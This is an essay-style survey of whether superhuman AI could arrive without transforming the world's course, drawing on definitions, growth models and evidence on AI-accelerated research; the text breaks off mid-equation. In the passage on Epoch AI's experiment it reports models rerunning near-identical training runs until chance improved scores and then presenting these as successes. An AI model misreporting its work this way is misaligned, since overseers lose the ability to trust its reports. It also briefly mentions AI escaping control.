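# Whether transformative AI could leave the world's trajectory roughly unchanged

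## What counts as an unchanged course for the world

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most people who write about it expect AI that outperforms humans to have effects on that scale, through faster economic growth, many new technologies arriving quickly, or a shift in who holds power. A smaller number think the world could adopt such systems and stay much the same, with growth rates, governments and working lives that someone from the 2020s would recognize. Whether that is possible depends on facts about economies, companies and states, and also on what "unchanged" means, since writers have used the word in several different senses.

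### Impact and ability

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Many later writers start from this definition. Under it, transformative AI cannot leave the world's course unchanged, because an AI that did so would not count as transformative.

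Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all cognitive work. The term refers only to what a system can do, so it leaves open whether such AI must have effects large enough to change the world's course.

Karnofsky's post also gives a second, more detailed definition of transformative AI, which depends more on what a system can do. An AI system qualifies if it could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of the required size. It also qualifies if it could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages. Finally, AI qualifies if a technology built around it, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition. Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies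 the other. A system that passed the test about jobs could leave the world's course unchanged if nobody used it.

The post also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Karnofsky judged that such a system would "likely (though not definitely)" be transformative in the first sense, and the dispute is over the cases in which it would not be. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition of the post says the system might not meet the detailed definition if it cost more than the human workers it could replace. Karnofsky thought this minor, because computing quickly gets cheaper and would close the gap. Cheaper computing would not by itself close the gap if the system's owner chose not to use it, or if it thought faster than the world around it could respond.

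Later writers have not always distinguished AI's impact from its ability. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry does, reserving the term for effects and treating superintelligence as a matter of capabilities. Economists are less consistent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as algorithms that let machines perform every economically valuable task better than people "and thereby, if implemented, fully automate human labor". This definition describes an ability, and whether that ability changes the world depends on the condition "if implemented". *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, instead uses an effect as the threshold, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average. Yet *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*,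 by the same three economists, offers "country of geniuses in a data center" as one description of the technology, which is an ability. Treating such an ability as if it were the effect assumes that superhuman AI must transform the world.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) found existing definitions of transformative AI too vague and proposed three levels. At every level the change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. Transformative AI, the middle level, would affect most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, probably with a widespread rise in productivity.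 Radically transformative AI would change the long-run trend in measures of human progress. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted two such measures, world GDP and war-making capacity, over about four thousand years on logarithmic axes, and both rise sharply at the industrial revolution. No single technology, including electricity, has affected these measures as broadly as the industrial revolution did.

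Only the radical level matches Karnofsky's bar. Unlike Karnofsky's first definition, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's graded scheme defines each level by *potential* impact. An AI could therefore count as radically transformative and still change nothing, though this may be very improbable.

Their middle level also helps to show how much the world can change and still count as "unchanged". Electricity transformed homes and factories while the steady growth of the industrial era continued. If superhuman AI had a similar effect, daily life would change in many ways, but the world would arguably still be on its old course. Karnofsky's higher bar is easy to underrate. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered his definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was already widespread.

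### What a trajectory is

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, define a trajectory as the path that civilization takes over the entire future period in which it could continue to exist. To draw one, choose the important attributes of civilization, such as population, output and technology, and plot them against time. Baum and colleagues sort the possible paths into four classes:

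- status quo trajectories, on which civilization persists in a state broadly similar to today's;
- catastrophe trajectories, on which one or more events do it significant harm, up to and including extinction;
- technological transformation trajectories, on which radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course;
- astronomical trajectories, on which it expands beyond its home planet.

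The classes overlap, since a breakthrough could lead to a catastrophe or to the settlement of space. Superhuman AI in an unchanged world would be an odd case for this scheme, because civilization would stay in the first class despite the breakthrough.

Which attributes to plot is partly an ethical choice. Someone who cares about total welfare has more reason to track population than someone who cares about average welfare. The choice matters especially here because Baum and colleagues count as human civilization any civilization that traces back to the present population, including one led by machines that people built. Population and output could in principle continue smoothly through a complete change of rulers, and a chart of those two alone would miss the change, so the attributes have to include who holds power. Allan Dafoe's definition of transformative AI, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone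 quote, includes power alongside welfare and wealth, presumably for a similar reason.

### State, trend, and the trend in the trend

Even with the attributes settled, "unchanged" is still ambiguous. Baum and colleagues note that it could refer to the state of civilization, the trends in that state, or the trends in those trends. Mathematically, these are a quantity and its first and second time derivatives. For example, world population is large, it is rising, and the rise is slowing.

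Suppose superhuman AI arrives and world output then follows one of two paths. On one path it stays exactly where it is. On the other it grows by 3% a year, roughly its recent pace:

$$Y(t) = Y_0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad Y(t) = Y_0 \times 1.03^{\,t}$$

Judged by its state, the first world is unchanged and the second is not. At 3% a year output doubles about every 23 years. It reaches 19 times its present level after a century, about 370 times after two, and some seven trillion times after a thousand years, by which point it is hard to say what the number would even measure. Judged by trend, the verdicts swap. The growing world is doing what it did before AI, while the flat one has lost the growth that industrial societies have had for two centuries. (The trend here is the percentage rate, which is the slope of the *logarithm* of output. The slope of output itself rises forever under constant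 percentage growth, so a literal reading of "first derivative" would give the wrong answer.)

Economists have a more exact version of the trend test. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) takes as its baseline two regularities known as the Kaldor facts: output per person has grown at a roughly constant long-run rate, and labor has received a roughly constant share of output. If both still held after the arrival of superhuman AI, the economy would be unchanged in a measurable sense.

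Trammell and Korinek also observe that over longer horizons constant exponential growth looks like a "recent historical anomaly", because growth accelerated when the industrial revolution began. The third sense of "unchanged" is therefore very permissive, since another acceleration could fit the pattern of the last ten thousand years. Baum and colleagues similarly note that some forecasts of radical change through AI are themselves extrapolations of a trend, the steady improvement of computer chips. The third sense is not much use if it counts even an explosion of machine intelligence as "unchanged".

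Baum and colleagues therefore define a status quo trajectory more narrowly, as one with no radical change to either the state of civilization or its underlying trends. Its important attributes stay in a form "broadly recognizable to current observers". They cite United Nations projections with a 95% range for world population in 2100 of about 9.5 billion to about 13.5 billion, and any path in that range could still count as status quo. Growth of 3% a year would fit the definition for decades, until compounding changed the economy too much to qualify. An economy that stopped growing would stay recognizable for longer, but whether it qualifies depends on whether the end of growth counts as a radical break in the trend.

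Another relevant distinction, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is between changes that only shift humanity's trajectory in time and changes that alter its shape. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* describes the contrast as "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the trajectory as the value of humanity at each moment, *v(t)*, rather than its output or population. An "advancement" replaces *v(t)* with *v(t + δ)*, so that every later stage arrives δ years early, and a delay does the same with a negative δ. Other changes alter the curve's shape by raising it, stretching it upward or compressing it so that history runs faster throughout.

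AI might deliver within ten years the discoveries people would otherwise have made over the next hundred, after which progress would resume its former pace. People alive at the time would say the world had been transformed, but over a long enough timescale its trajectory would have much the same shape, shifted about ninety years earlier. Ord warns that apparent changes of shape often turn out to be such shifts. Agriculture, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably brought forward something that was coming anyway. By the standard of Baum and colleagues, however, a ninety-year shift is a radical change for the people who live through it, and the world has left the status quo trajectory wherever it ends up.

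### Stable, or not changed yet

A world can look the same for two different reasons. One is a stable equilibrium, in which forces push the world back toward its previous state after a disturbance, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. If an attribute *x* changes at a rate *f(x)*, it is in equilibrium at a value *x\** where *f(x\*) = 0*, and the equilibrium is stable if *f* is positive just below *x\** and negative just above. A small deviation then dies away. A large one may not, just as a hard enough push sends the marble over the rim, and superhuman AI would be a large disturbance.

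Lock-in is the persistence of an arrangement that has become very hard to leave. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone illustrate it with the QWERTY keyboard layout, which was patented in 1878 and is now widely thought inferior to the alternatives. The restoring force is customers' familiarity with QWERTY. A manufacturer who tries a better layout loses customers who have already learned the old one, and so goes back to it.

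The attribute in equilibrium may also be a growth rate, in which case the world keeps changing at a steady pace. Trammell and Korinek summarize a mechanism that could produce this in the industrial era. Machines need workers to run them, and capital accumulates as output grows while labor does not, so labor becomes scarce and limits output. Inventors then earn most from technology that makes each worker more productive. If all technological progress takes that form and people save a constant fraction of their income, capital and output grow at the same rate and labor's share of income holds steady. An economy that accumulated machines without such inventions would run into diminishing returns, and its growth would fall. The mechanism works as long as machines are a poor substitute for people. Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI as AI that makes machines a good enough substitute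 for people that capital can drive growth on its own.

In a delay, the marble is on a slope, either held in place or only beginning to roll, and there is no restoring force. In Ord's framework, a delay is most naturally drawn as a flat stretch at the present level, after which the old curve resumes. The flat stretch looks exactly like an equilibrium while it lasts.

It is hard to tell from current economic data whether the economy's course is stable or just hasn't changed yet. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the US economy to 2030 under several assumptions about AI. In their modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In their extreme scenario, it is 32% higher and growing by 15% a year, a rate at which output doubles about every five years. Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after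 2027. Measured use of AI has grown rapidly while its effects on the labor market have been fairly muted, and Korinek and colleagues point out that this fits both a lasting modest path and the early part of an extreme one. A few more years of muted effects would not show which path the economy is on. Evidence of stability would have to show either that the economy returned to its earlier course after a disturbance large enough to move it, or that an identified mechanism would bring it back.

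"The world could stay on course" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that civilization remains recognizable for some decades after superhuman AI arrives, which could be true simply because the transformation is delayed. Britain in 1780 was some decades into its industrial revolution and still largely a country of farms and villages, so even a transformation that is underway can leave a generation or more in familiar surroundings. The stronger claim is that civilization remains recognizable indefinitely, which requires a stable equilibrium that survives later shocks. Baum and colleagues doubt that the status quo, under any reasonable interpretation, would last into the distant future even without superhuman AI, but this has little bearing on the weaker claim.

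### Four ways the world might stay on course

Writers who take the possibility seriously have suggested four ways in which superhuman AI might arrive without a transformation.

Economists suggest that the world's course could stay roughly unchanged because of bottlenecks, which are steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit the speed of the whole process. Agrawal and colleagues, introducing work by the economist Ben Jones, give physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption as examples in research and development. On this account, the world would still change at roughly its usual pace even if everyone were free to use superhuman AI.

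A single actor might instead deliberately keep the world on its current course. The company, state or group that controls the most capable system could use it to stop anyone else from building one, and for nothing else of consequence.

If several powers have superhuman AI or are close to it, no single power may be able to impose such a block. They might still restrain one another by threatening to retaliate against or sabotage any rival that pushes ahead, or by agreeing to limit what they all build and deploy.

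Finally, familiar institutions might be durable enough to absorb AI. Governments, courts, markets and firms would still decide who owns what and who rules, and AI would work within them much as earlier technologies have.

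## Why the present course is not expected to last even without superhuman AI

All four of these ways of staying on course assume that the world has a settled course. Several writers doubt that it does, mostly for reasons that would hold even if nobody built superhuman AI.

### Past upheavals and a finite Earth

Baum and colleagues think that civilization will most likely either die out or transform. The Sun is growing warmer and larger, and will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. Major extinctions have also happened often enough that a civilization like today's would be unlikely to last another billion years. Agriculture and industry each transformed human life, so another change of that size would have precedents. Technology and society are also changing fast, which Baum and colleagues take as a sign that some major transformation will come relatively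 soon.

These reasons apply on very different timescales. The warming of the Sun has no bearing on the next million years. Fossils show five great mass extinctions in a little over 500 million years, or about one per hundred million years, which puts the chance of one in the next ten thousand years at about one in ten thousand. The risk from dangers that people create, such as nuclear war, could be much larger, but it can't be estimated from fossils. Agriculture and industry are only two events, too few to give a rate. Of these reasons, only the speed of present change suggests a break within centuries, and that evidence is ambiguous because rapid change is itself one of the trends that a status quo trajectory would continue.

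Baum and colleagues concede that they may underestimate how durable today's civilization is. Past upheavals may no longer be a guide, modern societies may be good at avoiding or surviving catastrophes, and radical technologies and space travel may prove hard to achieve. They think it at least as possible that they overestimate its durability, because people living inside a civilization may see it as sturdier than it is. Industry, for example, arose only once, in Britain, and then spread. The Chinese, Greeks, Indians and Romans all had advanced agricultural societies with large trading networks but never developed it. If industry required an unusual combination of expensive labor, cheap energy and suitable institutions, survivors of a global catastrophe might not develop it again.

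Baum and colleagues also allow that very powerful technology could improve the status quo without taking civilization off its present course. Nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI might reduce or even eliminate poverty, disease and environmental damage, "resulting in excellent versions of status quo trajectories". This is a broad use of "status quo", since a world without disease would look strange to people today.

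### Bostrom's four futures

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) sorts humanity's possible futures by level of technological development. Humanity could go extinct, collapse and recover repeatedly, level off at a plateau, or reach a "posthuman" condition. A posthuman condition requires at least one very large change, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years. The "human condition" covers everything from the earliest humans up to that threshold, so it is much broader than the status quo. A world ten times richer than today's, with different governments and much better medicine, could still be on a plateau in Bostrom's sense.

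Bostrom finds recurrent collapse unlikely to go on forever. Its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization, including any that saw it coming, and yet too weak to kill everyone. Each cycle also brings another chance of extinction or of a breakthrough to the posthuman level. If that chance is at least *p* every time, the probability that the pattern survives *n* cycles is at most

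$$(1-p)^n,$$

which shrinks toward zero. With *p* at 5%, the pattern has less than a 1% chance of lasting 90 cycles. It could continue indefinitely only if the chance of breaking out fell quickly enough from one cycle to the next.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates cycles of collapse and recovery over a thousand years. In the model, technology grows by a fixed amount each year while a stock of resources runs down. Civilization collapses when the stock is empty or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for some decades, and restarts with part of its original resources. Across ten scenarios, civilization was technologically active for between 38% and 100% of the time. One scenario, "Ouroboros", starts with 800 units of resources, uses 1.3 a year, and recovers 35% of the original stock after 70 dormant years. With those values, the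 first collapse comes after about 615 years and the next about 285 years later.

Partial recovery of resources is a plausible example of the balancing mechanism that Bostrom says recurrent collapse would need. But the simulation can't show that the cycle would last, because the model leaves out extinction and breakthroughs, either of which could end it. Blanco and colleagues also chose most of the model's numbers to fit the scenarios' stories rather than basing them on observations.

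A plateau could come at about the present level or somewhat above it. Bostrom calls a plateau at the present level implausible, because humanity would have reached its final condition just when change is exceptionally rapid. It would also break long-established trends. Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. A sevenfold increase by 2050 requires growth of about 4.6% a year from 2007. Even at 3% a year, output in 2050 would be about three and a half times its 2007 level.

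Technology would level off above today's level only if something stopped it there. Bostrom sees no law of physics that would do so. Difficulty alone would not be enough, because a long series of feasible steps can still be completed given enough time. The obstacle would have to be complexity that nobody could overcome by trial and error or by testing parts separately, and it would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route at once.

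People might instead choose to stop developing technology. Bostrom thinks a permanent plateau would require this unwillingness to be widespread and enforced in every country, and against every underground movement, for tens of thousands of years or more. Whatever brought this about would also have to leave the human condition intact, which global mind control or intensive surveillance might not do. A ban that lasted only two centuries could still keep the world familiar for about eight generations.

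Bostrom does consider a plateau more durable than recurrent collapse. A very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance and population control could choose to preserve the status quo. Technology and output might then stay at the same level for a very long time, though replacing today's governments with such a system would itself be a significant change.

Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that, unless research effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. The conjecture therefore gives more support to the claim that superhuman AI will eventually arrive than to any particular claim about its effect on the world.

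### The galaxy's atoms

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues from arithmetic that recent economic growth cannot last. Suppose world output grows by 2% a year, so that it doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it will have grown by a factor of

$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}.$$

A high estimate of the Milky Way's mass is 4.5 × 10¹² times that of the Sun, which is about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. Dividing by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, gives a generous count of the atoms available:

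$$\frac{4.5 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \times 10^{30}}{1.67 \times 10^{-27}} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{69}.$$

Each atom in the galaxy would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Nobody could bring in matter from outside the galaxy, because leaving it within 8,200 years would require traveling faster than light.

The result does not depend much on the details. A thousand times as many atoms would allow only about 350 more years of growth, and halving the growth rate would double the time to about 16,000 years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a similar, earlier calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. He assumed that output doubles every fifteen years, which multiplies it by 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years.

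Growth in energy use could reach a limit much sooner. *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* (2024) cites an estimate by Balbi and Lingam that 1% annual growth in energy use would make Earth uninhabitable in about a thousand years. All the energy used ends up as waste heat, so switching to a cleaner source would not help. The limit applies only to energy used on Earth, and output can grow faster than energy use if people use energy more efficiently.

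Karnofsky concludes that growth will stagnate, explode until it reaches physical limits, or end in collapse. He thinks stagnation is not the most likely outcome, because growth has sped up over the long run.

Some readers objected that value need not scale with matter. A better song or medicine can be worth more without containing more atoms, so creativity might keep growth going after the supply of matter runs out. In a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky accepts that this is conceivable and works out what it would require. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person who lived a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach this total value in about 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of that growth would require each of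 those lives to be some 20 billion times better still.

Even if 2% growth continued for ten thousand years, almost everything else about human life would change beyond recognition. The expectation that the present course won't last therefore doesn't depend on a mathematical proof that 2% growth must end, and Karnofsky says the argument was never meant as one.

### Growth that fades

Growth could also end undramatically, through falling population. Charles Jones works out how in *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022). In many economic models, living standards rise because people discover new ideas, and fewer people discover fewer of them. In the simplest version, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to population. If population shrinks at a rate *η*, the growth rate *g* shrinks at the same rate, and all future growth adds up to a finite amount:

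$$g(t) = g_0 e^{-\eta t}, \qquad \int_0^\infty g(t)\,dt = \frac{g_0}{\eta}.$$

Income per person then levels off at its present level times *e* raised to the power *g₀/η*. If both rates are 1% a year, that is about 2.7 times today's income. Jones also considers a version in which ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In that version, income ends up only about 60 to 90% above today's, and knowledge covers half the distance to its final level in 85 to 133 years. With a constant population, by contrast, living standards would keep rising without limit, but more and more slowly.

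Global fertility may already be too low to keep population stable. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate global fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 children per woman, and the replacement rate at about 2.20. The difference is within measurement error. If current trends continue, the two economists expect population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056. The United Nations' medium projection puts the peak at 10.29 billion in 2084.

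Jones notes that the decline might reverse if groups with high fertility became a larger share of the population. If it did not, the world would still change even though living standards were stable, because a population of eight billion shrinking by 1% a year would fall to roughly 50 million after five centuries. Jones's result also depends on people being the source of new ideas, which superhuman AI could change.

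Growth might slow even without a fall in population. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Callum Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon, in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the same pattern in the United States. If an economy added 2% of its *starting* size each year, its growth rate would be below 0.7% after a century. After 8,200 years it would be 165 times its starting size, so the number of atoms in the galaxy would not limit it. However, Philippon finds that the size of the yearly gains changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, so another such change could interrupt a long additive trend.

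The world could become unrecognizable even if growth ended. *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Scenario modeling* (Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2024) developed the ten scenarios for the next thousand years that Blanco and colleagues later simulated. Energy use grows slowly in three of them and stops growing in another three, one of which has a civilization that is no longer biological.

### How soon the present course would have to end

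People often ask why the limit in Karnofsky's calculation should matter now, when it is thousands of years away. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers that he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would, and that far more people may live in the distant future than in the next few generations. Those are good reasons to care about the long run, but they are not evidence that the present course will end soon. If output grew 2% a year, it would be about 4.4 times its present level after 75 years, still far below a limit set by the number of atoms.

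The calculation is also consistent with a gradual slowdown. If growth fell steadily from 2% a year to zero over three centuries, output would level off at about 20 times today's. In any 25-year period the growth rate would fall by only about a sixth of a percentage point, which few people would notice among ordinary booms and recessions.

Bostrom's case against a plateau also does not imply that the present course will end soon. He suggests that a few hundred or a few thousand years might be ample time for his four futures to play out, and he sets timescales aside when asking whether technology could level off. Baum and colleagues expect a major transformation "relatively soon", but they base this only on today's rapid change. Bostrom's case and Karnofsky's calculation are both consistent with a world that acquires superhuman AI and still looks fairly ordinary for several generations. Ruling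 that out would require an argument about what superhuman AI itself would do.

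## The argument from superhuman ability to a changed world

The usual argument that superhuman AI would change the world has five premises:

1. Superhuman AI can do nearly all research and other cognitive work.
2. People can copy it as fast as computing power allows.
3. Someone who is able to use it widely will do so.
4. Wide use speeds up technology and output beyond their present trends.
5. Nothing afterwards restores the old course.

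If all five premises are true, the world leaves the status quo trajectory, so it can stay on course only as long as at least one is false. The conclusion is less secure than any single premise. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give this route to a changed world a chance of 0.9⁵, or 59%. There are other routes. For example, an AI that escaped human control could change the world without anyone deciding to use it.

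Michael Dickens, writing for animal welfare advocates in March 2026, argued that either AI progress slows, because it hits a natural limit or people choose to stop, or superhuman AI makes the world radically strange, with "no plausible middle ground." Dickens was objecting to plans that assume extremely capable AI will coexist with factory farms, agricultural lobbies and present-day law. Dickens roughly estimated that AI working a hundred times faster than people could develop five centuries' worth of technology in about five years, and argued that even AI that never surpassed a 99th-percentile human would put almost everyone out of work.

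Karnofsky also expects great change before AI is far beyond human ability. He thinks that once people have roughly human-level AI that is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what they intend, the world will probably change so much that almost any outcome becomes possible, including good ones. He makes this point while arguing that humanity might avoid an AI takeover with some luck. Dickens goes further and rules out every case between stalled progress and radical change, such as a world where superhuman AI exists but its owner hardly uses it.

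### AI as a researcher

The premise that superhuman AI can do nearly all research is almost true by definition. It could still fail if every research project needs the few tasks that AI can't do, or if AI that is better at each separate task still can't carry out a whole project. Today's systems are not superhuman, but they have already sped up research in one field, AI development.

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would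 not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the speed-up.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated doubling may be too high, because Anthropic's index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

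Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a faster individual does not speed up a whole company to the same degree. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, noted instead that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argued that coding agents alone had therefore more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

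The speed-up comes mainly from AI that assists human researchers, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. AI working alone has done much worse in tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on GPUs, the chips that train AI, and told them to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers that the models had never seen. At similar training times, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying methods it already knew. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, then presented the results as successes in their write-ups.

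Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably encountered the human technique in training but still failed to solve the task fully, so they had difficulty carrying out even a known idea. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they also report that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The comparison also covers only one technique. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a broader test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

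METR's and Epoch AI's results are compatible, because AI can double the pace of research when people choose the questions and check the answers, yet still do badly when it runs a project alone. Neither result shows what a superhuman system would do. But if METR's result is even roughly right, AI well below superhuman ability has already sped up one kind of research, and it is hard to see why much better AI would have less effect.

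### Workers that people can copy

Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years. A developer that has trained an AI system can start another copy whenever it has enough spare computing power.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, made a rough estimate of what a copy would cost. They took a human brain to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² a year, and a dollar's worth of AI hardware to perform 2 × 10¹⁸ a year:

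$$\frac{3 \times 10^{22}}{2 \times 10^{18}} = 15{,}000.$$

On these figures, $15,000 of hardware matches the computing power of one brain, and $1 billion matches about 67,000 brains. The estimate's weakest assumption is that AI software is as efficient as a brain. A system that needed a hundred times as much computing power would cost $1.5 million per copy, and few employers would choose it over a person for ordinary work.

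Much therefore depends on how quickly the software becomes more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers, and distinguishes them from capability gains, which let AI take over new kinds of task. A lasting acceleration needs both. If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, the tasks that still need people end up limiting the pace of research. If capability improves without efficiency, the number of AI researchers grows too slowly to keep up as new ideas get harder to find.

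### Why someone would use it

The simplest reason to expect wide use is profit. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, labor accounts for 70% of output, so a company whose AI could replace most labor at lower cost could earn a large share of the world's income. Governments would also have military reasons to use AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent very fast growth, but that this would generally require lasting global coordination, and perhaps control over many separate actors as the cost of training AI falls.

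The premise that someone will use superhuman AI widely is more likely to hold when more actors have it. Suppose ten developers each have it, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, compared with 80% for a single developer. The premise is therefore weakest when one holder keeps others from getting superhuman AI, since that holder might use it only to block rivals or leave most of its power unused.

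Anthropic's recent history illustrates the pull toward using AI. In an essay on September 12, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. The doubling shows that a company whose leader worried publicly about the pace had been using AI heavily to increase it. It is not evidence that the call failed, because most of the year that METR examined came before Amodei's essay.

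### From research effort to growth

Economists often describe technological progress with an equation for the production of ideas:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, S^{\lambda} A^{\phi}.$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, or how much an economy can produce from given inputs, and *dA/dt* is how fast it rises over time *t*. *S* is research effort, roughly the number of human and AI researchers, adjusted for their productivity. The constant *δ* sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *φ* measures how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive *φ* means earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and a negative *φ* means the remaining ideas are harder to find.

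Dividing both sides by *A* gives technology's growth rate, *g*:

$$g = \delta\, S^{\lambda} A^{\phi - 1}.$$

On a steady path *g* is constant. When *φ* is below 1, technology's own rise pulls *g* down, so research effort has to grow just fast enough to cancel the effect. If effort grows at a rate *n*, this happens when *λn* equals *(1 − φ)g*, and so

$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}.$$

Take *λ* = 1 and *φ* = −2. Each doubling of technology then takes eight times as much research effort on a steady path. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3% a year and doubles roughly every 52 years. If AI makes research effort double every year, *n* is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, and technology grows by about 23% a year, doubling every three years. (These are continuous rates. A continuous rate of 23% adds up to 26% over a full year.)

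The growth rate of technology would approach 23% gradually. If research effort had been growing by 4% a year and then began to double annually, the growth rate would be about 2.5% after one year, 11% after four and close to 23% after ten. By then technology would be at 3.9 times its starting level, a gain that would have taken about a century at the old rate. Unlike the arguments from physical limits and past upheavals, this equation gives a timescale. It implies that the present course would end within a few years of research effort starting to double annually.

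*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation with *λ* = 3/4 and *φ* = −1.4, which also gives slightly more than 1% growth when effort grows by 4% a year. It assumes that effective research effort grows fivefold a year once AI contributes as much research as people do, and treats this as a conservative estimate. After ten years, technology reaches about 50 times its initial level, which would take more than 300 years without AI. The difference between 100 and 300 years comes mostly from the assumed growth in effort, so the forecast depends heavily on how fast computing power and software efficiency can increase.

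Erdil and Besiroglu trust such equations partly because they fit several facts about the past. Growth sped up over the long run when better technology supported more people, who in turn found more ideas. Economic growth stopped accelerating as population growth slowed in the twentieth century. Long-run growth has also stayed at or below about 3% a year, roughly as fast as populations grow. Other economists think institutions such as property rights play a more fundamental role. If they are right, adding researchers might achieve less. The equation also leaves out bottlenecks, which could hold growth far below these figures.

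### Output that buys more AI

So far the growth of research effort has been an assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu show how the economy could produce that growth itself. When machines can do the work of people, output can pay for more machines, which produce more output and do more research. They write output as

$$Y = A K^{\beta},$$

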